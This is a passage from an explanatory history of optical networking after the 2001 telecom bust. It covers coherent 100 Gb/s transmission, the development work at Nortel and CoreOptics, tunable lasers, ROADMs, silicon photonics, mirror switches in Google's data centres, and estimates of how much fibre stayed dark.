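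The DSP must also correct the phase, because the reference laser is never exactly in step with the transmitter's laser. Most 100 Gb/s systems use quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK), in which each symbol has one of four phases, 90 degrees apart, and so carries two bits. If the DSP multiplies every measured phase by four, the four possibilities coincide, since four times 90 degrees is a full turn, leaving four times the drift between the lasers. The DSP can average this over neighbouring symbols, divide it by four and subtract the result from each measured phase. It then identifies which phase the transmitter sent for each symbol, and uses extra bits in the signal to correct most of the errors.

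### Ten times the capacity on the same fibre

A coherent signal with two bits per symbol on each of its two polarisations carries four bits per symbol, one for each of the four 25 Gb/s streams in a 100 Gb/s signal. Error correction raises each stream to about 30 Gb/s, so the transmitter sends about 120 Gb/s.

The table ignores those extra bits. The last column applies to 1,000 kilometres of standard fibre, before any correction.

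| Method | Line rate | Symbols per second | Bits per symbol | Symbols that one pulse smears across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off, direct detection | 10 Gb/s | 10 billion | 1 | 14 |
| On-off, direct detection | 40 Gb/s | 40 billion | 1 | 220 |
| QPSK on two polarisations, coherent | 40 Gb/s | 10 billion | 4 | 14 |
| QPSK on two polarisations, coherent | 100 Gb/s | 25 billion | 4 | 85 |

At 40 Gb/s, the coherent signal smears no more than an old 10 Gb/s signal, and the DSP can also remove the smearing. Roberts told Gazettabyte that carriers could use the coherent receiver anywhere a 10 Gb/s wavelength worked.

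Sending fewer symbols also makes the signal narrower. At 30 billion symbols a second it takes up roughly 30 gigahertz of spectrum, which fits in the standard 50-gigahertz channel. An on-off signal at 100 Gb/s would spill into the neighbouring channels. On a route with 80 wavelengths, the upgrade looks like this:

before: 80 × 10 Gb/s = 0.8 Tb/s

after: 80 × 100 Gb/s = 8 Tb/s

With a full band of 96 wavelengths, Cisco advertised 9.6 Tb/s over as much as 3,000 kilometres without regeneration.

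Coherent transmission suited carriers after the bust because they could keep nearly everything they had buried. Joindot and Gosselin wrote that operators wanted to change only the equipment and ruled out adding amplifier sites to improve performance. Carriers could also buy the new transmitters and receivers one wavelength at a time.

### Why engineers dropped the idea and came back to it

Researchers had studied coherent detection intensively in the 1980s, partly for its sensitivity. A bright reference laser multiplies a faint signal (the term 4SR), so a link can run further between regenerators. But the EDFA extended that distance with ordinary receivers, and researchers abandoned coherent detection in the early 1990s.

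The early receivers were also very hard to build because their electronics had to keep the reference laser locked to the incoming light, and control loops made from separate parts reacted too slowly to do this well. A digital receiver avoids the problem because the DSP can correct the drift between the laser and the incoming light after the measurement.

Nortel's team came back to coherent detection through a more modest product. Dispersion is predictable, so a transmitter can distort each pulse in the opposite way, and the fibre then undoes the distortion. In 2005 Nortel introduced a chip that did this at 10 Gb/s. It replaced the costly spools of compensating fibre and worked with an ordinary receiver. Competitors claimed the method had no future because the distorted pulses had high peaks of power, which cause other distortions in glass. According to Roberts, it took a few years to persuade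 people.

The key circuit was a digital-to-analogue converter that produced more than 21 billion samples a second, twice the line rate of 10.7 Gb/s. Nortel had built it in CMOS, the standard process for computer chips. Roberts and his colleagues realised that an analogue-to-digital converter could run just as fast, which was the speed they needed for coherent detection at 40 Gb/s, with four streams of about 10 Gb/s each. Four of the group sketched the remaining parts on a whiteboard and concluded that they could build the system.

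Nortel tested its new analogue-to-digital converter in 2006. It then put four of the converters and the DSP on one chip about 15 millimetres square. Peter Schvan, whose group designed the converter, said that Nortel could afford to make the full chip only once, and that the chip worked the first time.

Nortel launched the system in March 2008 with two customers, TDC in Denmark and Neos Networks in Britain, according to Converge Digest's *Nortel Introduces 40G/100G Adaptive Optical Engine* (2008). In late 2009 the system's chip carried 100 Gb/s over 893 kilometres of Verizon's network between Paris and Frankfurt. Nortel's 100 Gb/s system put two tones of 50 Gb/s each into one channel, so the chip, which was designed for 40 Gb/s, had to run only about a quarter faster.

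Verizon had already sent 100 Gb/s over 300 miles of its own fibre between Miami and Tampa in 2007, in a field trial with Bell Labs, but that system used direct detection. Glenn Wellbrock, who worked on the trial for Verizon, recalled in Gazettabyte's *Glenn Wellbrock's engineering roots* that three people worked through the night to keep it running until executives could see it in the morning. Winzer of Bell Labs later presented the trial as proof that networks could carry far more traffic, according to IEEE ComSoc. Wellbrock, however, concluded that direct detection wouldn't scale, and his team worked with Nortel on coherent detection instead.

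### Who paid, and for how many engineers

More than 100 people worked on Nortel's coherent system, including specialists in microwave radio, optics and high-speed circuits. Nortel paid for them while cutting back elsewhere. If Nortel spent roughly as much on research per head as JDS Uniphase did, 100 people would have cost about $15 million a year. Chip manufacturing may have added much to that.

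An equipment maker was better placed than a component maker to take this risk because it had much higher gross margins and could recover the cost of the chip by selling complete systems.

Venture capital funded CoreOptics, the other team whose finances are fairly well known. The chip and module company, which had most of its staff in Germany, started in 2001, according to Converge Digest (2010). It raised $15 million in November 2003, an achievement "in such a tough environment," its chairman said in Lightwave's *CoreOptics closes $15-million Series C funding* (2003). It raised $28 million more in 2006. Another $25 million in May 2008 brought the total to more than $90 million, and by then the company had over 115 engineers, according to Converge Digest's *CoreOptics Raises $25 Million for 10/40/100 Gbps Optical Modules* (2008).

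Some of this money came from companies that wanted the technology. CoreOptics' investors included the T-Com Venture Fund, linked to the German carrier T-Com, and the equipment maker Nokia Siemens Networks, which also bought CoreOptics' products. Nokia Siemens Networks later took a stake in ClariPhy, another coherent chip company, alongside its venture investors, according to TelecomLead's *Nokia Siemens Networks picks up stake in ClariPhy*.

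Like Nortel, CoreOptics sold signal processing for 10 Gb/s links before it sold coherent receivers. Its early chips compared the smeared signal with the patterns that different bit sequences would produce, and chose the most likely sequence. CoreOptics marketed its products as a way to cut the initial cost of a network, because carriers could leave out dispersion compensators and the more complex amplifiers they required. Carriers cared most about initial cost after 2001, so both companies had something to sell while they worked on coherent receivers, which were harder to develop.

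By 2010 CoreOptics was supplying coherent 40 Gb/s modules to Cisco, which agreed that May to buy the company for about $99 million, according to Hardy (2010), in *Cisco to acquire CoreOptics*. The price included retention payments for staff. The technology worked and large companies were buying it, but after nine years the investors as a group had at best roughly recovered their money, so an investor who correctly predicted the future of optical transmission in 2001 could still have earned almost nothing from it.

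Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, and Ciena bought its optical business in March 2010. By May, Ciena was using Nortel's coherent technology in one of its own products, according to Converge Digest's *Ciena Adopts 40G Coherent Technology from Nortel* (2010).

The teams at Nortel and CoreOptics together had little more than 200 people, while JDS Uniphase alone cut more than 1,800 research jobs between 2001 and 2005. Other companies contributed too, and by 2010 Alcatel-Lucent, Infinera and Huawei were developing coherent systems, according to Gazettabyte's *Cisco Systems' coherent power move*. Even so, a few well-chosen projects were enough to produce the decade's most important advance in transmission in an industry that had lost most of its research money.

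### One format for 100 Gb/s

In the summer of 2008 the Optical Internetworking Forum (OIF), an association of carriers, equipment makers and component makers, began work on a common design for long-distance 100 Gb/s transmission. Its members did not want to repeat the scattered development of 40 Gb/s. Two larger standards bodies, the IEEE and the ITU-T, were already defining how 100 Gb/s data should be formatted, so the OIF concentrated on the optical hardware. It chose a single method, QPSK on two polarisations with coherent detection.

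Hanna reports in *Is DP-QPSK the endgame for 100 Gbits/sec?* that some engineers thought the choice of DP-QPSK was premature. Nortel had launched its first coherent product only months earlier, and nobody had sold a 100 Gb/s version. If another method had turned out to be cheaper, the whole industry would have backed the wrong one. Joe Berthold, a former president of the OIF, acknowledged that there were alternatives and said the needs of long-haul networks had influenced the decision.

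The industry was short of money and could hardly afford to try every approach. Wellbrock said the shared work would help to "focus and minimize the industry's investment". In 2009 the OIF's *100G Ultra Long Haul DWDM Framework Document* set out the format and divided the transceiver into standard building blocks. A component maker could then design one of these blocks and hope to sell it to several equipment makers. The OIF also left some room for later changes. In its March 2010 transmitter agreement, it allowed up to 32 billion symbols a second and tried not to tie the part to one format, according to Converge Digest's *OIF Approves 100G Transmitter* (2010).

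Carriers were slow to buy. In 2010 Mark Lutkowitz of the market research firm Telecom Pragmatics told Gazettabyte that it would be a long time before either 40 or 100 Gb/s dominated, because 10 Gb/s equipment was widespread and still getting cheaper. Some of his competitors expected the 100 Gb/s market to take off in 2014. Ciena credits its own 2013 chip with making 100 Gb/s coherent transmission mainstream. Ciena has an interest in that claim, but the date fits the 10 Tb/s systems on sale by then.

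### Silicon that other customers paid for

A coherent receiver moves the hardest part of the work from optics to silicon. At 100 Gb/s, each of its four analog-to-digital converters takes about 60 billion samples a second. The chip's logic runs at less than 1 gigahertz, according to *Towards Real-Time Implementation of Coherent Optical Communication* (2009), so the digital signal processor has to divide the samples among at least 60 parallel copies of the same circuit. That takes an enormous number of transistors, which must be cheap and use little power.

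Optical companies designed these chips but did not have to pay for most of the progress that made them possible. Chip manufacturers improved CMOS for computers, phones and other products that sell in far greater numbers than long-haul receivers. The collapse in fibre spending barely affected that market, and DSP designers could use each new CMOS generation as it became available.

Ciena's 2013 receiver chip performed 70 trillion operations a second, according to the company's *Flexibility of Coherent Optical Transceivers*. A later one performs 1,600 trillion, according to Gazettabyte's *How DSP smarts continue to improve optical transport*. Most of that 23-fold gain probably came from smaller transistors, though better circuit design must have helped.

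The integrated optical chips that component makers shelved after 2001 had no such help, because hardly anyone outside telecoms needed them yet.

### Did the bust delay coherent systems?

The bust clearly delayed 40 Gb/s. Carriers were testing it in 2001, analysts expected it in 2003 after one postponement, and suppliers were only moving to it in earnest in 2008. Five years is a reasonable estimate of the delay, though engineering problems caused some of it. In 2001 modulators and their drivers were in very short supply, and manufacturers could not make enough working photodiodes.

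The silicon for coherent systems was probably not ready in 2001. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a chip in 2001 held less than a fifth as many as a same-sized chip in 2006, when Nortel tested its converter. Nortel could not easily have spread the work over several chips either. At six bits per sample, four converters running at 21 billion samples a second produce about 500 Gb/s of data, twelve times the line rate, all of which would have had to travel between the chips. Fast converters were then separate devices that were expensive and used a lot of power.

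Before anyone had a fast enough chip, laboratories tested the mathematics by recording a short burst of the signal on an oscilloscope and processing it later on a computer. A commercial product still needed continuous processing in real time. Nortel's 2008 paper reported continuous real-time measurements at 40 Gb/s, according to Physics Today's *Optics Express focus issue features breakthroughs in coherent communication*.

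With more money, Nortel could have started on the converter earlier and taken more risks with the design, because it could have afforded a second attempt. That might have saved a year or two, but probably no budget could have put a coherent system on sale in 2002.

The bust may even have led Nortel to coherent detection sooner. If the boom had continued, carriers might have laid new fibre for 40 Gb/s, and Nortel's engineers would have spent the next few years improving dispersion compensators. DiPerna said the team looked for a new approach because it could no longer ask customers to build new fibre networks. But PMD would have become worse at 100 Gb/s, and someone would probably have turned to coherent detection by then even without the bust.

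Spare capacity probably slowed sales of coherent equipment after 2008 more than it had slowed the invention before then. Carriers might have waited a year or two anyway because early equipment is always expensive, but those with empty wavelengths had even less reason to hurry.

### Coherent optics in the AI boom

Coherent receivers began as large circuit cards for routes of a thousand kilometres or more. In 2020 the OIF published 400ZR, a specification for a 400 Gb/s coherent module that plugs directly into a router and links data centres up to about 120 kilometres apart. Attempts to combine routers and optics go back to the late 1990s, but Heavy Reading's *Making IPoDWDM a Reality* (2024), which equipment vendors sponsored, treats 400 Gb/s as the turning point.

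By March 2025, coherent links were starting to move inside the largest data centres, according to Buscaino in *Coherent Optics Grows Older and Goes Shorter*. There they compete with direct detection, which is simpler and tolerates dispersion over such short distances at lower speeds. As speeds rise, dispersion affects even short links more, and the DSP's price and power use matter more than how far the signal can travel.

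The main customers have also changed. Wellbrock, who retired from Verizon in 2025, said that companies such as Google and Microsoft had driven down the cost of the plug-in modules and tunable lasers that carriers had helped to pioneer. He said they might buy a million of a device when Verizon was buying 100.

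## What other innovations did buyers still pay for?

After 2001, the maker of a new optical part had to show a carrier how much money the part would save and how soon. Coherent receivers met that requirement because they multiplied the capacity of fibre that carriers already owned. Most of the decade's other successful products saved money on spare parts, electronics or custom designs.

The aim had already changed by May 2001, when Jozef Straus, head of JDS Uniphase, told a laser conference that carriers' revenues were not keeping up with the cost of extra bandwidth. According to MIT Technology Review's *Fast Fiber Goes on a Diet* (2001), he promised parts that would let carriers expand gradually instead of replacing whole systems. One was an amplifier that would count the wavelengths passing through it and adjust itself, so carriers could add a wavelength without sending technicians to remote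 sites.

In 2005 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a four-year study involving more than 40 companies and universities. It concluded that the industry's future lay in links shorter than a kilometre. *Electronics-photonics must converge* (2005) reported that parts connected directly to processors would have to perform about as well as telecom parts but cost 100 to 1,000 times less. Component makers needed to make tens or hundreds of thousands of units to reach economies of scale, but too many suppliers were making parts to too many specifications.

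### Tunable lasers

A WDM system with 32 wavelengths and ordinary lasers needs 32 kinds of transmitter, and the carrier has to keep a spare of each. A tunable laser can produce any of the wavelengths, so one kind of spare covers them all. During the boom, engineers wanted tunable lasers mainly for networks that could set up new connections in seconds. Slides from UC Santa Barbara list spares first as a side benefit, then as one of the two leading uses in the weaker market. The other leading use was setting a transmitter's wavelength once, at installation.

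In *Making the business case for tunable lasers* (2002), Kevin Affolter, marketing director of the tunable-laser maker Agility, calculated how much a carrier could save on spare lasers in a network with four sites and 256 transmitters. With fixed lasers, the carrier keeps 32 spares at a central depot at $10,000 each, for a total of $320,000. With tunable spares at $11,000 each, it keeps one at each site for a total of $44,000, saving $276,000.

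If the carrier also makes all 256 working transmitters tunable, it pays another $256,000, which uses up nearly the whole saving. It buys 28 fewer transmitters but pays the higher price on the other 260. If p is the price premium as a fraction of $10,000, then

net saving = $280,000 − $2,600,000 × p

The carrier in the example breaks even at a premium of just under 11% and would lose $110,000 at 15%. The break-even premium is within the range given by Elby, a conference speaker who wanted to pay at most 10% to 15% more for a tunable laser and its electronics, according to Lightwave's *Warning*.

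Affolter added $310,000 a year for maintaining 31 extra product codes. But a supplier's code covers every network that uses the part, so he shouldn't have charged the full cost to one small network.

Most carriers were still slow to buy tunable lasers. They had stocks of fixed-wavelength lasers to use up first, according to Light Reading's *Tough Times for Tunable Lasers*. Lightwave's *Hurry up and wait* reported that carriers had little interest in any upgrade, even one that promised lower operating costs.

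*Tunable-lasers market grows despite slump* (Pool, 2002) reported that Fujitsu was already using lasers that tuned over four wavelengths in 2001. The Yankee Group, a research firm, expected annual sales of tunable lasers to grow from $50 million to $2 billion by 2006. The $2 billion was nearly as much as RHK later forecast for all optoelectronic components in 2002. Agility planned to raise its capacity from 50,000 lasers to a million by 2003. But by October 2002, an analyst expected no volume sales before 2004, and some start-ups were running out of money, according to Lightwave's *Tunables tune up* (2002).

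Carriers had switched to tunable transmitters by about 2010, according to Gazettabyte's *ROADMs*. Start-ups and the component divisions of large equipment makers had paid for most of the development, and many of them did not last long enough to benefit.

### Reconfigurable add-drop multiplexers

A reconfigurable optical add-drop multiplexer (ROADM) lets some wavelengths pass through a network site as light and diverts others to local customers. Earlier sites used fixed filters. To change which wavelengths a site diverted, a carrier had to insert new filters and interrupt service, according to a Cisco brochure.

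In September 2003 Verizon installed what Lightwave's *Verizon deploys new network featuring ROADM technology for Texas A&M* (2003) describes as the first fully reconfigurable system in live use. Suppliers sold well over $100 million of WDM equipment containing ROADMs in 2004, according to Lightwave's *Timing right for ROADMs?* (2005). Early buyers included the Japanese carrier NTT and US cable companies. ROADM sales grew 46% a year from 2005 to 2009, or about 4.5-fold in total, according to Gazettabyte.

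Suppliers promoted the ROADM as a way to reroute wavelengths from a control centre without sending a technician. But Verizon's Wellbrock told Gazettabyte that carriers seldom changed an established route, because they had to program the new one by hand and send engineers to both ends. Early ROADMs also fixed a signal's wavelength and direction at the point where it entered the network.

ROADMs saved carriers money mainly on electronics. Without a ROADM, a site that only passes a signal along may need two transponders, one to turn the light into an electrical signal and another to turn it back into light, so a wavelength that crosses ten such sites could need 20. Wellbrock estimated that ROADMs had halved costs in the network behind FiOS, Verizon's fibre service for homes. By about 2010, Verizon had more than 2,000 ROADMs in its city and regional networks.

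How much a ROADM saved depended on where in the network it was installed. A business development director at ADVA, which did not yet sell ROADMs, told Lightwave that carriers also had to buy extra amplifiers and dispersion compensators to cover every route a signal might take. At the edge of the network, a ROADM module cost around $10,000, while Glenn Thurston of BTI Photonic Systems said a technician there could make a change by hand with a piece of fiber for about $5.

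### Fibre to the home and standard modules

Verizon's FiOS network was the largest ROADM deployment of its time, according to Cablefax. The carriers' surplus fibre ran mostly between and around cities and did not reach people's houses. Each home on a fibre network needs its own laser and detector, which have to be cheap but only need to work over short distances.

In 2003 BellSouth, SBC and Verizon adopted common technical requirements for fibre to homes and businesses, so suppliers could make one design for all three carriers. According to Weber (2003), in *Optoelectronics*, fibre was still a distant fourth behind telephone-line, cable and fixed wireless broadband, and a package of internet, telephone and television cost around $130 a month. An industry group expected installations to rise by 330% that year.

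The carriers paid for the construction themselves, partly to compete with cable companies. They were also waiting for regulators to decide whether they would have to lease the new fibre to competitors. By May 2005 US carriers were spending billions of dollars on fibre access, according to a Fujitsu director quoted by Lightwave.

Standard pluggable transceivers cut costs in a similar way. A transceiver combines a transmitter and a receiver in one module. A pluggable one slides into a socket, so a buyer can replace a faulty module without replacing the whole circuit card. Under a multi-source agreement, competing suppliers use the same dimensions, connector and electrical signals, so a buyer can change suppliers without redesigning its equipment.

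Suppliers had made agreements like this for short links before the bust. The bust seems to have slowed the spread of optical modules, including pluggable ones. Eric Mantion, an analyst at In-Stat/MDR, told Weber that most optical equipment would already have used modules if the downturn hadn't made companies reluctant to try anything new. He expected module sales to grow from $1 billion in 2002 to $3.5 billion in 2007. Hausken's estimate for 2005 was only about $1 billion, though he may have counted a narrower group of products.

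Carriers also became more interested in coarse WDM, which uses fewer, more widely spaced wavelengths. The wavelengths can drift more without interfering with each other, so the lasers don't need cooling. According to Weber, suppliers had begun to promote it to what an analyst called "cash-strapped carriers". Google later used uncooled lasers on four such wavelengths in its data centres, and other companies then adopted the design in a multi-source agreement.

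### Silicon photonics

Silicon photonics makes modulators, detectors and light-guiding channels with the manufacturing methods used for electronic chips. Silicon emits light poorly, so the laser has to use another material. The main attraction is low cost at high volume. *Scaling capacity of fiber-optic transmission systems via silicon photonics* (Shi, Tian and Gervais, 2020) says that most optical parts don't improve as their features shrink, so companies can make them on older production lines that the chip industry has already paid for.

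Luxtera, a Californian start-up, began its research in 2001. In 2003 it and the California Institute of Technology won a small Air Force contract, and the US defence research agency DARPA funded Luxtera heavily until 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Making Connections*. In March 2005 Luxtera announced a 10 Gb/s modulator made with a process Freescale used for microprocessors. Its chief executive said products were "just around the corner, not years in the future", according to *World's First 10Gbit CMOS Photonics Platform* (2005).

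Luxtera unveiled its first product, Blazar, 29 months later. It was a 40 Gb/s optical cable priced the same as a 20 Gb/s one, according to Laser Focus World's *Luxtera unveils first CMOS photonics product, a 40G optical active cable* (2007). MIT Technology Review's *Silicon Optics* (2007) put the price of a 300-metre cable at less than $1,000. Blazar fitted a standard socket, according to Converge Digest's *Luxtera Introduces 40 Gbps CMOS Photonics Device for Infiniband* (2007), so customers could try it without redesigning their computers.

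Public money also paid for parts that other companies later used. In 2005, DARPA started a programme to put all the parts of an optical circuit on silicon. A team led by MIT developed a germanium detector, and one at the University of California, Santa Barbara developed a hybrid laser that became a critical part of Intel's products, according to DARPA's *EPIC* (2020). After Intel built a four-channel 50 Gb/s prototype with a hybrid laser and a germanium detector, Luxtera's chief executive replied that his company was already selling 40 Gb/s products (IEEE Spectrum, *Intel Brings Integrated Silicon Optics Closer*). Intel announced its first silicon photonics shipments, of 100 Gb/s transceivers for data centres, in August 2016 (Feldman, 2016, *Intel Paves the Way for Silicon Photonics with First Shipping Products*).

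For several years Luxtera did not have enough customers. Between 2009 and 2011, its products went mostly into supercomputers, including military ones. By 2018, about 17 years after it began its research, it had shipped millions of transceivers to the largest data-centre companies. More money in 2003 might have produced a better modulator sooner, but it could not have created those buyers.

Luxtera set out to put optics and electronics on one chip, but eventually separated them. Shi and colleagues explain that this lets companies make the electronics on an advanced production line and the optics on a cheaper, older one. Since 2018, commercial chip factories have also made silicon photonics for outside designers, so a new company no longer needs its own plant.

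The Department of Defense and DARPA have reason to present their funding as decisive. DARPA says its programme influenced more than 70% of the world router market, mainly on the grounds that Cisco and Juniper bought companies it had funded. This is a generous measure of influence. Still, Luxtera received public money in the worst years of the bust, when many component makers were abandoning integrated indium phosphide chips. In 2020 DARPA expected silicon photonics sales to exceed $1 billion that year.

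### Switches made from tiny mirrors

The boom's most ambitious optical switches used two arrays of tiny mirrors. A mirror in the first array tilts to aim the beam from an incoming fibre at a mirror in the second, which sends it into the chosen outgoing fibre. Carriers could route whole wavelengths this way without converting them to electrical signals.

Lucent was shipping a switch with two sets of 256 mirrors in May 2001, according to Light Reading's *Lucent Ships Lambda Routers*. One customer was Global Crossing, which was in bankruptcy proceedings by the summer of 2002. Nortel had paid about $3.25 billion in shares in March 2000 for Xros, a 90-employee start-up developing a switch with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Nortel cancelled the project two years later, before commercial trials.

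Smaller mirror switches were still selling for use in cities, according to eWeek's *For Optical Switches, Less Is More*. Nortel blamed the market for its decision not to release its large mirror switch, and carriers did not want switches that large at the time. But sources quoted in Light Reading's *Nortel confirms it won't be releasing the switch technology* (2002) said that development had stalled and that the original mirror design was practical only in a huge switch.

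Buyers still paid for mirrors inside ROADMs. Lumentum, which JDS Uniphase spun off in 2015, says in *MEMS Mirrors and the Evolution of Optical Switching in AI Data Centers* that it has shipped more than 150,000 mirror-based modules that direct individual wavelengths. Carriers have used these modules widely since the mid-2000s.

Large mirror switches returned in about 2013, in Google's data centres. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google used them to replace the top layer of electronic switches, which connects large blocks of the network. A mirror reflects light at any data rate, so Google could keep the same switches as it moved from 40 to 400 Gb/s links. The switches take milliseconds to change a connection, which is far too slow to direct individual data packets but fast enough to rearrange the links between blocks.

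Google bought the switches from a vendor for the first several years, but had trouble maintaining their reliability and quality at scale. It then designed its own switch with 136 inputs and 136 outputs. Each array has 176 mirrors, and Google uses the best 136. One camera per array monitors all of its mirrors, whereas older designs needed separate monitoring hardware for each mirror. The switch uses at most 108 watts and costs less per port than an electronic switch of the same throughput. Google had made and installed tens of thousands by 2022.

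Google also adapted the circulator, a part that lets one fibre carry signals in both directions. Telecom companies had used circulators in modest numbers, often in fibre amplifiers. Circulators halved the number of fibres and switch ports Google needed.

Urata and colleagues credit the telecom bubble with a significant amount of the early investment in optical switching. Google's switches are therefore a good example of a technique that outlasted its first market, but Google had no finished product to revive. It needed suppliers to make and test tens to hundreds of switches a week, far more than telecom demand had ever supported, and it had to develop its own test and assembly equipment.

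Google does not sell its switches, so other companies are competing to supply the rest of the market, according to Fierce Network's *Optical circuit switching is about to storm the data center market*. Lumentum introduced two models for AI data centres in 2025, according to its *Optical Circuit Switches in AI Hyperscale Data Centers* (2025).

### Did hard times make innovation more useful?

Tunable lasers and ROADMs are the best evidence that buyers still paid for other innovations. During the boom, suppliers had promised networks that carriers could reconfigure on command, which most carriers didn't need yet. After the crash, suppliers had to find savings for carriers in the networks they already ran. Engineers were already developing tunable lasers before the bust, so the bust did more to change how companies sold them than to inspire their invention.

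Most of the projects that survived had a quick payback, and for many carriers even a quick payback was too slow. A carrier that bought four tunable spares instead of 32 fixed ones spent less on the first day. A ROADM could also make a new network cheaper to build. Products that cost more up front, such as the 40 Gb/s systems that carriers had postponed, did worse. Suppliers were impatient too. In October 2002, Lucent cancelled a new data switch the same month it went on general sale, according to IT World Canada's *Lucent kills MPLS switch*.

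Companies may have cancelled many other useful projects too early for anyone to know what they would have saved. The long-term projects that survived had funding from outside the struggling telecom industry. Luxtera had defence money, and Google could pay for its switches out of its own network budget. Google allowed 15% of its network costs for optical switching because its studies suggested benefits worth more than twice as much. Few carriers in 2002 could have taken that risk on a switch that their suppliers were still struggling to build.

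## What became of the unused fibre and idle factories?

Carriers had little interest in new optical parts after 2001, mainly because they already owned more fibre than they could use. Two claims about this glut still circulate, that carriers were using only 2.7% of US fibre in 2002 and that 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the crash. Both seem to come from real estimates that are now repeated without their definitions.

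### How much fibre was dark?

A cable can have strands with no equipment on them, and its lit strands can have empty wavelengths. The two shares multiply:

share of potential capacity lit = share of strands lit × share of wavelengths lit on those strands

TeleGeography, a research firm that tracks network capacity, estimated that carriers had lit about 10% of the wavelengths on the 10% of fibre strands that carried traffic, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003). On those figures, 90% of strands were dark and about 99% of potential capacity was unlit.

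The 2.7% figure appears in Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, which Techdirt discussed in *The Internet Was Never Growing So Fast* in September 2002. Dreazen credited TeleGeography and described the figure as a share of "installed fiber", which sounds like a count of strands, but TeleGeography usually measured capacity. In *How far behind are we?*, a post on a South African forum, Karnaugh reproduced a TeleGeography announcement that carriers had lit 3% of the maximum possible bandwidth between cities in Europe and the United States. For New York, the share was 2.8%, or 22.6 of 818.2 Tb/s. TeleGeography's estimate of the share of intercity cables in use in 2004 was higher, at about 11%, according to Wired (2004).

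So the 2.7% very probably measured capacity, not the number of fibre strands. WHTop's *TeleGeography Releases Metro Fiber Data* (2002) reproduces another possible source, which also measured capacity. This was TeleGeography's August 2002 finding that business internet connections in the largest US markets used less than 3% of lit long-haul capacity.

The Fortune article *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025) repeated the 85% to 95% range without citing a source. The range most likely came from another Wall Street Journal article, *Why the Glut In Fiber Lines Remains Huge* (Young, 2005), which reported that about 85% of US fibre lines were dark and that carriers were using less than 5% of total transmission capacity. Someone probably combined the 85% of lines that were dark and the 95% of capacity that was unused into one range. Young's figures also covered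 all the fibre in the ground, regardless of when carriers laid it.

Other researchers found much more fibre in use. A March 2001 Merrill Lynch study became known for its estimate that carriers used 3% of their active capacity on average, but it also estimated that they had lit 35% of their fibre (Hardy, 2002, *Is too much fiber not enough?*). The consultancy TeleChoice found about 150 of an average 690 strands lit on 22 routes between US cities (Channel Futures, 2001). PointEast Research surveyed more than 30 North American carriers and found that they had lit 41.8% of the capacity of their installed WDM systems (Light Reading, 2003, *Carriers Light Up Long Haul*).

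| Estimate | What it measured | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch, 2001 | US strands | 35% |
| Merrill Lynch, 2001 | Average use of active US capacity | 3% |
| TeleChoice, 2001 | Strands on 22 US routes | 22% |
| PointEast, 2003 | Capacity of installed WDM systems | 41.8% |
| TeleGeography, 2004 | Intercity cables, US and Europe | 11% |
| Young, 2005 | US strands | about 15% |
| Young, 2005 | Total US transmission capacity | under 5% |

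Some of these sources had an interest in the answer. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* reports that the top telecom client of TeleChoice, which denied that there was a widespread glut, was the fibre owner Williams Communications. The fibre maker OFS Fitel predicted a shortage by the winter of 2002. It took Merrill Lynch's newer estimate that carriers used 10.7% of their capacity on average, and assumed that traffic peaked at ten times the average, so carriers would need 107% of their capacity. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were only five or six times the average, which would require 54% to 64% of capacity. Prices for capacity between US cities fell by more than half in the year to mid-2004, so a general shortage hadn't arrived.

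Carriers normally leave a lot of fibre dark, though. OFS Fitel told Hardy that carriers had historically lit 30% to 60% of their strands. According to *What's the difference between lit capacity and potential capacity?* (Mauldin, 2017), carriers had lit less than 25% of potential capacity on many undersea routes over the previous five years. If US carriers had lit 10% to 15% of their strands in the early 2000s, they had roughly two to six times as much fibre as usual for their needs. That is a serious glut, but much smaller than the 2.7% figure suggests.

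Unused capacity was spread unevenly across undersea routes. Laser Focus World reported that in early 2003 carriers had lit only 1.1 of a possible 30.6 Tb/s within Asia, compared with 2.7 of 12.3 Tb/s across the Atlantic.

### Why buried fibre keeps its value

Carriers spend far more on rights of way and digging than on the fibre itself. In Seattle, telecom companies paid $1 million a mile or more to build their networks, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). Once a company had opened a trench, it could add strands cheaply, so it made sense to lay cables with as many as 432 strands and leave empty ducts beside the cables.

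Fibre also lasts a long time. Rich Mack of the research firm KMI told Hardy that engineers might specify it for 25 or 30 years, although a carrier might lay more after 10 or 15. Unlit fibre uses no electricity and has no moving parts. The owner still has to repair damaged cables and pay for rights of way, but this costs much less than digging again. Old fibre can also carry far more data than its builders planned when carriers put new equipment at the ends, as they later did with coherent receivers.

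Upgrading the equipment at the ends was much less useful on the first undersea fibre cables, which had electronic regenerators on the seabed. Owners retired cables laid between 1988 and 1993 well before the end of their 25-year design life, although all but one still worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *New Life For Undersea Fiber*. TAT-8, the first across the Atlantic, carried 560 Mb/s in total, while a single wavelength on the newest cables carried 10 Gb/s. A scientific group wanted to use the old cables for seismology and ocean research. TAT-14, which opened in 2001 with optical amplifiers, stayed in service until December 2020.

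In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko (2023) had the impression that much of the fibre laid on land around 2000 was never lit because better fibre came on the market. Carriers had commonly buried four conduits and filled only one, and some later pulled new fibre through the empty ones. If he is right, the conduits kept their value better than some of the fibre. Odlyzko was relying on what people in the industry had told him, and he asked for solid data from even one large carrier.

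Max Nelson of OFS Fitel predicted in 2002 that fibre needing dispersion compensation at 10 Gb/s would be useless at 40 Gb/s. Coherent receivers removed much of that problem, so carriers could use more of the old fibre than he expected. But according to Communications of the ACM, a decade after the crash nobody had a clear idea how much of it remained unlit.

### Bankruptcies and bandwidth prices

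Some networks failed before they were finished. A group led by the Canadian carrier 360networks spent an estimated $10 million on a loop through downtown Bellevue, near Seattle, but stopped before pulling cable through all of it. 360networks filed for bankruptcy protection in June 2001 with none of the loop's fibre lit, according to The Seattle Times.

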